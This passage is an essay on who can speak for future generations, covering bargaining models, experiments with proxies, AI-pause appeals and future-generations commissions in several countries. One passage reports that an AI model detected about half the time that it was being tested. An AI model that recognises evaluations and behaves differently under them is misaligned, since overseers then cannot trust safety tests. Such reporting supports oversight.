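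Protecting the living from extinction could also make lock-in more likely. Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development might go wrong, including that enforcing it might create a powerful apparatus that could push the world toward totalitarianism. A frightened public might reasonably accept that apparatus to survive, but later generations would have to live under it.

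## What gives a claim to speak for future people its weight

Where the interests of the living do not protect later generations, somebody alive could still object on their behalf. A finance minister, the head of an AI company or a teenager on a climate march can announce what people in 2200 will want. The political theorist Michael Saward calls this a representative claim, meaning a public claim to speak for some group, whether or not the group has authorized it. Setälä applies Saward's idea to people not yet born, and notes that anyone can represent them in this sense by saying in public what their interests might be.

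The moral force of a claim to speak for future people is the strength of the reason it gives for deciding differently, even if everybody ignores that reason. Its bargaining weight depends on what the other parties do. Suppose A and B care only about themselves and are dividing the 100 they gain from a project that will cost later people 300. A philosopher who tells them about the 300 is right, but they will still split the money 50/50. A landowner whose field they need could demand 20 for the sake of posterity and change their terms considerably, even if the landowner then kept the money.

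### Mistakes about the future and indifference to it

Setälä thinks governments fail future generations in two ways. The first is misrepresentation, a mistaken or self-serving account of later people's interests. For example, a city misrepresents its residents' grandchildren if it tears up its tram lines because it is sure they will all want to drive. The second is negligence, a failure to give later people's interests proper consideration, even when the account of them is accurate. If engineers warn that a dam will fail in 80 years and the council spends the repair money on a stadium, the council is negligent.

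Negligence can start long before the council votes, when an issue never reaches the agenda or officials don't bother to find out what a policy will do. Officials who haven't looked into a policy's effects will probably also describe future people's interests badly, so Setälä warns that apparent misrepresentation may actually be negligence. In the clearest cases of negligence, everyone understands the claim and thinks it relevant, but the government ignores it under pressure from an interest group or most voters.

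Better information helps against misrepresentation. Setälä puts most hope in forums where randomly selected citizens hear from experts and argue in small groups with a moderator. She expects these forums to help less against negligence. A claim made for future people will probably count for little if it goes against the interests of most participants. Participants may even strengthen one another's preference for the present, and future people can't be there to object that their conclusion is unreasonable.

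### Why no proxy has a mandate

Voters authorize a politician by electing her and hold her accountable by voting her out, but people not yet born can do neither. Thompson points out that by the time some of them exist, their representatives will be gone.

Living people can object when someone claims to speak for them, without waiting for an election. If a senator claims to speak for steelworkers, they can tell a reporter that he never asked them. Setälä uses the term discursive accountability for this need to justify what one says on others' behalf to those who can answer back. When the claim is about future generations, only other living people can answer, and they are guessing too. Her examples of such claims range from keeping the environment livable to preserving particular cultural values and restoring an empire, and future people cannot disown any of them. On the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy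 reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that proxies may use future people to promote their own agenda, since those people cannot contradict them.

Some reformers want living voters to elect legislators to represent future people, which would make those legislators answerable to the living. Thompson discusses Andrew Dobson's proposal to give members of environmental groups an extra vote for such legislators. Kristian Ekeli would instead give every citizen a second vote for legislators of this kind, who could delay bills. Thompson objects that Dobson's plan violates the principle of equal votes, and that Ekeli's would require the government to decide which candidates were legitimate representatives of the future.

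González-Ricoy describes other kinds of representation that need no mandate. A court or an international organization may accept someone as a representative, which gives her a hearing, although judges have no special knowledge of life in 2200. A representative may also share the interests of the people she speaks for, as the young perhaps do with the unborn, but Setälä sees no guarantee that young people care more about the future than adults do. Finally, an independent expert may act as future people would have acted in her place, if she can work out what they would have done.

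### Where weight comes from instead

A group that speaks for future people without a mandate may still have weight because of its own money, labor or technology. Amodei argues in his November essay that Anthropic can pull other companies toward safer practices because they compete for the same recruits, and that this works best for the company in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that gains weight this way may add to the danger it hopes to reduce.

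The law can also give a proxy weight by letting it delay or veto decisions. Thompson's partial model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who protected the common people. They could veto legislation and force consideration of their own proposals, and they answered to nobody while in office. MacKenzie has proposed a second chamber of randomly selected citizens who could examine and delay any bill.

Information gives a proxy weight only with people who already care a little about those who come later. Suppose A and B each feel a fifth of any harm to later people as their own loss, but believe the harm from their project is 30. Their combined loss is then 12, which is less than the project yields, so they go ahead. If a proxy convinces them that the harm is really 300, their combined loss rises to 120, which is more than the project yields, and they drop it. If they felt none of the harm, correcting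 their estimate would not change their decision.

People with information may also lack the power to act on it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes researchers' tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

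A proxy can also bypass the decision makers and appeal to an audience that already cares. AI now has such an audience, though its members care for their own reasons. On the ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centers merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents in the late summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people who were unmoved by years of talk about extinction. An audience like this can push a government to act, but it may be satisfied with fewer data centers.

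### A proxy with a veto

Now give a proxy, C, a veto over A and B's project. C cares about later people enough to feel a tenth of the harm as its own loss of 30. If the three cannot agree, there is no project and each gets 0. Nash's rule extends to three parties, so they choose the shares of the 100 that maximize

x_A × x_B × (x_C − 30)

After C's loss, the project leaves A, B and C a total gain of 70, and the product of their gains is largest when they share it equally. So A and B get 23.3 each, and C gets 53.3, of which 30 makes up for the harm it feels. The project goes ahead, and later people still lose 300.

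C has plenty of bargaining weight, since its presence cuts the shares of A and B by more than half. But it has used it all for itself. The table shows how the outcome changes with how much C cares.

| Share of the harm C feels | C's loss | A and B get | C gets | Does the project go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3 each | 33.3 | Yes |
| 10% | 30 | 23.3 each | 53.3 | Yes |
| 20% | 60 | 13.3 each | 73.3 | Yes |
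| 30% | 90 | 3.3 each | 93.3 | Yes |
| 40% | 120 | 0 | 0 | No |

C blocks the project only if it feels more than a third of the harm, because its loss is then greater than the 100 that A and B can offer. Below that point, caring more increases the payment C receives but doesn't protect anybody. C also has a reason to exaggerate, since if it feels a tenth of the harm but persuades A and B that it feels 30 percent, the payment it receives rises from 53.3 to 93.3.

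A power to delay is worth much less. Suppose C can only hold up the project for a year, which would make A and B lose 5 each. Later people suffer the harm whether or not C cooperates, so C can bargain only over the 10 saved by starting at once. The three share that equally, and C gets 3.3. A veto that A and B can abolish has the same weakness. If they would lose 20 each by abolishing it, C gets 13.3, a third of the 40 they save by leaving it in place. In these cases, C's concern for later people does not increase what it gets.

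### A trustee who may not take payments

Suppose the law forbids C to accept side payments from A and B. The project then brings C only its loss of 30, so C blocks it. C would do so even if C felt just a hundredth of the harm, whereas C had to feel a third of it when side payments were allowed.

The ban also stops projects that should go ahead. A trustee who thought only of the harm would veto a project that gave the living 10,000 and left later people 3 worse off. It would be better to let A and B compensate later people without paying the trustee. Even if they gave up the whole 100 from their original project, later people would still be 200 short, and C would refuse. If the project yielded 1,000 instead, they could set aside 300 for later people and keep 700.

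Thompson similarly suggests a fund that governments would pay into when they damage the democratic process. The trustees would spend the money on repairs such as correcting defects in voting systems. He expects the fund to be too small for major problems. Compensation also has to last until the people it is for are alive, and the trustees in 2080 may want to spend it differently. No payment would compensate for extinction, because there would be nobody to receive it.

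Bans on payment are hard to enforce, since A and B might offer C a job after its term ends or a larger budget for its office. Thompson wants trustees whose only political ambition is what Thomas Hobbes called "fame after death". Such a trustee would be hard to bribe but might still be wrong about what later people need.

### What the rival AI appeals say about later people

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up could both claim to speak for future generations, though most prominent appeals do so only indirectly, if at all.

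In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people signed it. The concerns listed in the statement include loss of freedom, human economic obsolescence and possibly human extinction. All of these would affect future generations, whom the statement does not mention.

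In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and said that society might need "the option to buy time". It asked the US government to support an international effort to create that option. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text and endorses it. The letter says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but does not mention future generations. The signatories hardly need to speak for anyone else, because they would be in danger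 themselves and their employers need their labor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded his November proposals, Amodei (2026) first says that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. He then argues that companies should slow down, because "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI. These benefits would come soon enough for many people alive today.

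Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In reply, the newspaper cites the economist George Stigler, who argued long ago that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. Karnein's worry about proxies applies here too, though a self-interested speaker can still be right about the danger.

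Advocates of speed also talk about cures and abundance. Even people who want governments to prepare for a slowdown accept that it would have downsides. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists new cures and abundant robotic labor among the benefits at stake. But if a pause delays a cancer treatment by 18 months, the people who lose are mostly patients alive now.

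A delay in developing superintelligence matters to later people only if it lasts a very long time. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that a pause now would probably become permanent, because investment drives AI progress in the short run and progress would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. The post also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Most of the people who would miss out on superintelligence are not yet born, so this argument for speed depends on the interests of later people far more than an argument about today's cancer patients does.

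### What could decide between them

Future people cannot say which of these appeals they prefer, and counting signatures measures only support among people alive today. But some of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle part of it.

Suppose later people would have 4,000 units of life without superintelligence, 6,000 with safe superintelligence, and none after extinction. The risk of extinction is 20 percent today, and a pause would cut it to 10 percent. Let r be the chance that the pause becomes permanent.

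Build now: 0.8 × 6,000 = 4,800

Pause: (1 − r) × 0.9 × 6,000 + r × 4,000 = 5,400 − 1,400r

In this example, Wolajacy is right that building now is better than never building, by 4,800 to 4,000. Pausing is better than either unless r is above 43 percent. But if the pause cut the risk only to 18 percent, r would have to be below 13 percent for the pause to be worthwhile. A proxy for later people would therefore want to know how much safety research achieves in a year and how easily AI development could restart.

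Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. That is plausible, and outside evaluators could check it by seeing whether safety methods improve when companies slow down. As for restarting, wolajacy expects chips to keep improving in the long run even if investment collapses. This suggests a long delay more than a permanent one, which would be a serious loss to people living through it but a smaller one to later generations.

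The supposed benefits also need evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. No amount of evidence would settle all of the dispute, because people disagree about whether lives that never begin are a loss.

### Protecting the power to decide

Thompson would avoid much of this argument by having trustees protect only later people's capacity to make decisions together, and leave the decisions to them. We don't know whether people in 2200 will want national parks or need renewable fuels, but they will need some way to decide such things. In the modest version of his proposal, each generation leaves its successors at least as much democratic control as it has. He adapts this from John Locke, who allowed people to take land as property if they left "enough,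 and as good" for others. In a more demanding version, each generation gives its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own.

The narrow task makes misrepresentation easier to catch, because anyone can read a law and see whether a later majority could repeal it. No one today can check a claim that people in 2200 will want more robots. A trustee with strong views on taxes would also have less room to present them as the wishes of future people. The principle avoids the non-identity problem as well, because it protects whoever turns out to be a citizen.

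Thompson's principle would clearly rule out lock-in such as a permanent handover of government to AI systems, even if voters were happy with it, because a later majority could not take the power back. A gradual loss of influence would be just as objectionable under the principle, even if it made everyone rich.

Applied to the AI appeals, the principle favors the request in "Pacing the Frontier" because an option to slow down leaves the choice open. A ban on superintelligence is acceptable if later people can lift it. The 2025 statement allows this, because the public whose support it requires could be the public of 2080. A ban that could be enforced only by a police state would not be acceptable. Building a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would take the decision away from everyone born afterwards, unless the system reliably returned it to them.

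The principle has gaps. If A, B and C's project imposed a loss of 300 on later people but left their elections and courts intact, Thompson's trustees would have no grounds to object. The same goes for arsenic in the soil of a rice field. It is also unclear how far the principle covers extinction. Thompson assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state to belong to, but a duty to let future citizens govern themselves does not require that there be future citizens.

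Thompson also guesses at what later people will want, since he assumes they should have a voice in their laws. He keeps the guess small by leaving them free to change their voting system or use more referendums, but not to end democracy for their own successors. Someone who thinks a wise ruler would govern better than voters will not find the principle neutral.

Thompson would give the trustees modest powers, and he presents even these as speculative. They could temporarily stop a law that threatened future democratic control, subject to court review, and require governments to publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any damage to that control. He worries that trustees might use their position for their own ends, but thinks they are more likely to have too little power.

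If the court lets the law through, the trustees have gained only a delay and a public hearing, which won't help much if the public is indifferent. Thompson hopes that officials will write laws differently when they know they must defend them to people concerned with the future. He also expects trustees to grow into their role, and cites research showing that a role can change the attitudes and actions of whoever holds it.

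## Experiments in which someone represents future people

Thompson hopes that a role changes the person who holds it, and researchers can test this on a small scale. They can ask a student to speak for future people for ten minutes and see whether her group decides differently.

### A proxy among three students

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed that some living people play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with everyone else. In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls naming this group the Ministry of the Future and being shocked to learn that the Iroquois already considered such matters from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

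Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea with 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Each generation was a group of three students, and six successive generations formed a chain. Each of the first five chose between option A, which gave the group 3,600 yen to divide, and option B, which gave it 2,700. Each time a generation chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for all later generations. If every generation chose A, the fifth got nothing, whereas if every generation chose B, each got 2,700 yen.

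Choosing B cost each student about 300 yen, or roughly three US dollars at the time. Later groups could not repay the favor or recover money that an earlier group had taken.

In seven of the twelve chains, one student in each group drew a card that made her a proxy. Her instructions, as translated in an earlier version of the paper by Kamijo and colleagues, were to negotiate "with an eye towards maximizing the benefits of those that negotiate after your group". She had to tell the other two about her role, but had no extra vote and no veto. Her own pay still came out of whatever her group took, so she would normally earn more if she failed to persuade the group to take less.

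Groups with a proxy chose B 21 times out of 35 (60 percent), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28 percent) for groups without one. As a result, by the sixth generation the larger of the two sums had fallen from 3,600 yen to an average of 1,800 in the chains with proxies and 360 in the others.

The evidence is a little weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. If one compares the 12 chains instead, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

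### How the proxy changed the result

The proxies had little power to threaten the others. A group that failed to decide within ten minutes earned nothing, so any member could in principle have held out, but groups with a proxy took just under six minutes on average. The other two members could also have chosen A and paid the proxy 1,300 yen to agree. They would have kept 1,150 yen each, compared with only 900 yen per member from an even split under B.

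The proxies mostly talked, and this affected the other two members of their groups. Kamijo and colleagues recorded the discussions and had assistants classify 3,034 statements. In groups with a proxy, 54 percent of the ordinary members ended up favoring B, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without one. These ordinary members also spoke up for B somewhat more often and for A much less often. All 25 groups without a proxy reached agreement, 18 of them on A. Of the groups with a proxy whose final opinions are known, half agreed unanimously on B.

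Some proxies appointed to argue for B gave up or never tried. Thirty percent of the proxies who stated a final opinion favored A. In more than a quarter of the groups, nobody favored B by the end, not even the proxy.

The proxy seems to have mattered most in groups where at least one member cared less about others. A questionnaire about dividing money with a stranger was used to classify students as "prosocial" or not. When at least one member of a group was not prosocial, none of the 9 groups without a proxy chose B, compared with 13 of the 21 groups with one. When all three members were prosocial, the proxy made little difference (8 of 14 groups with one chose B, as did 7 of 16 without). But nine groups is a small sample, and the students filled in the questionnaire after making their choice, which may have influenced their answers.

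In terms of A and B's project, the proxy made the other parties feel a larger share of later people's losses as their own. Every student had seen the full table of payoffs, so she was not correcting their facts. Setälä expects discussion to help less against negligence than against mistakes about what later people need, but here it reduced negligence without correcting any such mistakes. That is some evidence against her pessimism, in a case where the cost was three dollars per person.

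Negotiation may not have been necessary. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) used a version of the game with one player per generation, so there was nobody to negotiate with. Some players first imagined themselves in the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. They were about 16 percent more likely to choose the sustainable option. Part of a proxy's effect may therefore come simply from making people think about the next generation.

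Obedience may also explain part of the effect. Kamijo and colleagues point out that their participants were Japanese students taking instructions from professors, and that the proxies may have felt strong pressure to do what the experimenters seemed to want.

### Voting when nobody speaks for the future

A group may also protect later people without appointing anyone to speak for them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which five people share a pool of 100 units and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. Each group has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

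When people decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool. Two had a full pool in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

Then Hauser and colleagues had each group vote. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and all of them received the median, the middle proposal by size. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

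This is surprising because selfish people had no reason to vote for restraint. In an ordinary game about shared resources, each voter benefits from a binding vote for restraint because everyone else has to hold back too. In this experiment, only later groups benefited, so a selfish voter should have proposed 20.

Voting helped partly because it stopped a minority from exhausting the pool. Suppose cooperators take 10 each and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, four cooperators and one other person take 60 and exhaust the pool, so all five people have to cooperate. If 68 percent of people are cooperators, the chance that a randomly chosen group of five are all cooperators is 15 percent. With a vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance of getting at least three is 81 percent.

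The vote also made more people willing to cooperate. Some participants wanted to leave enough for the next group, but not if someone else would take it anyway. Once the result applied to all five members, nobody could take advantage of their restraint, and the share of cooperators rose to 88 percent. At that rate, a group has a 99 percent chance of including at least three cooperators.

Voting failed when it bound only some of the players. In another 20 games, three players each took the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked. If the three take 10 each, the pool collapses if the other two take more than 20 between them. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' real choices to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations, and 84 percent survived under full voting, compared with 1.5 percent under partial voting. They compare partial voting with the Kyoto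 Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. A pause in AI development that bound only three of five developers would have the same weakness.

Whether voting preserves the pool also depends on the share of cooperators. If only 40 percent of people were cooperators, a group of five would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a cooperative majority. A large electorate with the same share would almost certainly vote to empty the pool. Kamijo and colleagues criticize Hauser's remedy for this, and it is one reason they wanted a proxy.

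### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Real societies rarely know how much they can extract before the damage becomes irreversible. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the voting experiment online with 415 people and a threshold of 40 units, but told some participants only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50.

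When participants knew the threshold, groups preserved the pool 17 percent of the time without a vote and 88 percent with one. When they did not know it, the figures were 23 and 85 percent. Uncertainty about the threshold made no statistically significant difference with or without a vote, although it has often reduced cooperation in other experiments.

Balmford and colleagues also worked out how much of the improvement came from the way they counted the choices. They took the choices of people who had not voted, treated them as votes, and simulated the results.

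| | Pools preserved, threshold known | Pools preserved, threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, counted as votes | 33% | 56% |
| Real votes | 90% | 78% |

When the threshold was known, most of the gain came from people choosing differently because they were voting, but when it was uncertain, most of the gain came from ignoring extreme choices.

These success rates are less reassuring over many generations. If each generation has an 88 percent chance of preserving the pool, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 27 percent. Only one of Kamijo's seven chains with proxies chose B all five times. To have a good chance of surviving the next thousand years, humanity would need far better odds in each generation than either game achieved.

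### Giving the proxy extra votes

A proxy and a vote each helped, and Dobson and Ekeli propose, in different ways, giving the proxy additional votes. In *Voting on behalf of a future generation*, Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2018) predicted that giving some voters an extra ballot to cast for later people would make those without one less likely to decide the result, which might change how they vote. In laboratory votes of this kind, some people who had supported an equal division with a future person switched to keeping more for the living once another player held the extra ballot.

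In the game with options A and B, extra ballots made sustainable choices more frequent, but such choices remained uncommon. A proxy who can argue with two other people for six minutes may therefore help later generations more than one who votes without discussion. Electing representatives does not always help either. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for their groups.

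### Trials outside the laboratory

Saijo's idea has grown into a movement called Future Design, which Saijo says was first tried in practice in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Kamijo and colleagues describe how their team has some local residents act as an imaginary future generation and negotiate a long-term vision for the district with others who speak for the present.

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later trials on water systems, waste, forests and public finance. In one, people who played the part of future residents produced markedly different visions of a town's water system in 2050. A large survey found that the same exercise made respondents more willing to pay higher water rates, especially those who were pessimistic about the future. Accepting a higher bill is better evidence than agreeing on a vision,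 which costs participants nothing, although the respondents only said they would pay more.

The review also lists failures. A study in Bangladesh found that a proxy for future people had a significant effect in rural areas and little effect in cities. Another found that imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organizations.

Kuo and colleagues ran an experiment in Taiwan with 950 people. About half imagined traveling to 2050 by time machine and wrote down what they found there. They then "returned" as representatives of future generations and chose between climate policies. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer a carbon tax to none. Everyone received the same small voucher, whatever they chose, and the instructions gave the representatives a strong hint about which answer the researchers hoped for.

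People's generosity also depends on who they think will come next. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies using Kamijo's game, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. Players made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to later members of their own group, and more selfish choices when the benefits would go to outsiders. This held for groups the researchers made up and for Japanese and Chinese nationality. A proxy might benefit from talking about "our grandchildren", but Thompson's point about descent suggests this appeal becomes less accurate the further ahead she looks.

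Self-interest helps too. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 percent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players generally left more in it, but not when they could hear a recording of other people chatting.

### How far the results carry over

In the original games, a group loses nothing by ruining things for its successors. The games are therefore a reasonable model of a slow lock-in that becomes oppressive only after today's voters have died, but a poor model of a sudden extinction, which would also kill the people making the decision.

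The stakes were tiny. Kamijo's students gave up about 300 yen each, and nobody in Balmford's experiment could earn a bonus of more than a dollar. Balmford and colleagues cite research in which the size of the stakes made little difference to behavior, but we can't infer from it what someone would do when a cure for her illness, or a company worth a trillion dollars, depended on the choice.

The players also agreed that taking less was safer for later groups, even when they didn't know the exact threshold. In the dispute over AI, by contrast, advocates of speed say that a long delay would itself hurt later people, so a group might hear from two proxies who want opposite things. A student told to act for later generations would then have to work out which proxy was right, and her sincerity would do little to help her decide.

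The participants were unusually well disposed, and perhaps easy to persuade. In half of Kamijo's groups all three members were prosocial, and a majority of Hauser's players cooperated before they could vote. They also faced no organized opponent. No company had invested in option A, paid for research supporting it or threatened to move somewhere with looser rules. The free players in partial voting came closest to this. They had no plan or common purpose, but they were enough to destroy nearly every pool.

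Finally, the later generations in these games were people who already existed. Kamijo's students could see some of them in the waiting room, which may have made them harder to ignore. In Balmford's experiment, another 316 people signed up, read the instructions and passed a comprehension test, then learned that an earlier group had emptied their pool. They could complain about this, and although they lost a possible bonus of up to a dollar, they kept their participation fee of 75 cents.

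## Offices and courts that act for future generations

The proxies in Kamijo's experiment spoke for ten minutes to two people who could not dismiss them. An official who represents future generations has to oppose ministers and legislators for years, while they control her budget and can usually abolish her post. A few parliaments have created such posts anyway. Courts have also considered what living people owe future generations, but only living people can bring the cases.

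### Israel's power to delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. The commission's own account, the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, includes a translation of the law. The Knesset had to send every bill to the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who identified those that might seriously affect future generations. His work covered 12 fields, from natural resources to technology. He could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state enterprises, and a summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill.

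The law told committee chairmen to schedule their debates so that the commissioner had "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an opinion, but it did not give him a veto. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) describes him as having an effective veto, presumably because of this clause, since nothing else in the law would let him hold up a bill.

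This power to delay was stronger when the other side had more to lose from waiting. In Israel, the Knesset dissolves if it fails to pass a budget in time, so a delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal to a finance minister.

Shoham was wary of using his power to delay bills. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that doing so risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He used the power rarely and behind the scenes, so it is hard to know which bills he changed. He publicly supported a bill to limit development along the Mediterranean coast. The Knesset passed a coastal protection law in 2004, but environmental groups had also campaigned for it, so we can't tell how much he contributed.

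Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The law had protected him from dismissal unless he misbehaved, became unable to work or committed a serious offense. It also set a timetable for choosing the next commissioner, but only "if at all possible". According to the foundation, Knesset members objected to the cost of the commission and to its authority to interfere in their work. One complained that the commission had failed to separate facts from moral judgments, which he considered the job of elected members.

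The Knesset formally abolished the commission in 2010. Five Knesset members tried to bring it back with the *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), which did not pass. The bill would have given a commissioner a single seven-year term, access to information from ministers and an invitation to committee debates. But its sponsors left out the guarantee of time to prepare, which had given Shoham most of his leverage.

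### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, who took office in 2008, had stronger powers over a narrower subject. He was an ombudsman for the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and any citizen could complain to him. He could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, with police backing, and could go to court. Jones and colleagues report that he handled more than 200 substantial cases a year and won many of them.

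In one case the commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, opposed a large straw-burning power plant at Szerencs, near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site. Local winegrowers also opposed the plant, and the developers never completed it. Fülöp's legal powers were useful to the winegrowers, and he gained living allies with a direct interest in the result. However, his office relied on complaints, which all came from living people, and Jones and colleagues think it spent a great deal of effort on these individual disputes.

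In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution. It merged the country's four ombudsmen into one office, made the commissioner for future generations a deputy, and cut his powers and budget. The same constitution requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations.

Jones and colleagues suspect that Fülöp's interventions against businesses and the government created pressure to weaken him. This is plausible, but the other ombudsmen lost their separate offices in the same reform, and they had not opposed power plants. A government that wanted fewer independent critics of any kind would also have had reason to make that reform.

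### Advice in Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to pursue long-term goals for the environment, health, equality and the economy. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies and can review what they do.

Accounts differ on whether public bodies must follow her recommendations. Jones and colleagues write that they must. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) says that a body may refuse if it publishes its reasons. The Act falls between the two. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from a formal review, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this review power only twice in seven years.

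Howe's best-known success came from giving advice. The Welsh government planned to build a £1.4 billion, 22.5-kilometer motorway to relieve the M4 near Newport. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that the money would do more good spent on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, canceled the road. Averchenkova and colleagues report that he publicly called the Act instrumental in his decision.

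Howe's opposition was one of several reasons Drakeford canceled the road. A public inquiry had recommended building it, so he was free to approve it, but he cited its cost and the damage to protected wetlands in his formal decision to refuse. Environmental groups had also fought the scheme for years. Howe had no power to stop the road, but the Act gave her argument legal standing with a minister who was already inclined to agree.

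Her office also found allies among lower-ranking officials. One person who had worked in such an office told Averchenkova and colleagues about looking for "frustrated champions", officials who knew better ways of doing things but could not get them adopted. These officials could cite the law to their superiors, and the commissioner could publicize their work or speak to whoever was blocking it.

The Welsh commissioner's post still exists. Supporters want the Welsh parliament, instead of the government, to appoint the commissioner, and they want the commissioner to be able to start legal challenges. Before the May 2026 election, some of them thought a change of government might reduce political support for the office.

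### Whether using power cost them their posts

Jones and colleagues see a dilemma in this record. Parliaments have quickly abolished or weakened the institutions with real power, and the ones they tolerate are too weak to make the changes that future generations may need. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) similarly finds that most existing proxies can voice the interests of future generations but can do little if governments ignore them.

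There is limited evidence that these bodies are abolished because of their power. There are only two clear cases of a strong proxy, and only in Israel did legislators cite the body's powers as a reason for ending it. Weak bodies are also abolished. The United Kingdom's Sustainable Development Commission, which the government closed in 2010, could only analyze and criticize government policy and had no law of its own to protect it.

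Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993. It has little formal power over legislation, but its 17 members are all members of parliament, drawn from every party, so they have votes and can speak to ministers in private. Jones and colleagues report that the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses to government reports on the future. To abolish the committee, the Finnish parliament would have to take a role away from its own members, whereas the Knesset could end the work of Israel's Commission for Future Generations by leaving the commissioner's post vacant. But the Finnish members also want to be re-elected, so they may be least willing to speak up when the interests of future generations conflict with those of their voters.

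A short-lived office can do more for future generations than one that lasts for 40 years without changing any decision. Fülöp had his full powers for less than four years, but a power plant that developers abandon while a strong commissioner is in office may never be built.

### A German case about future freedom

A constitutional court is harder to abolish than a commissioner, and a government has to obey its orders. But a court usually needs a claimant whose own rights are at stake. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed living people to challenge a burden that would fall on them later. The decision is known as *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer.

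The complainants were mostly young people in Germany, with others in Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. The law set yearly limits up to 2030 but left most of the policy for later years undecided.

The court began from Germany's constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". The judges interpreted this to mean that Germany must eventually stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Government advisers had estimated that from 2020 Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes and still do its share to limit warming to 1.75°C. Under the 2019 law, probably less than 1 gigatonne would be left after 2030, which is less than two years of emissions at Germany's 2020 rate.

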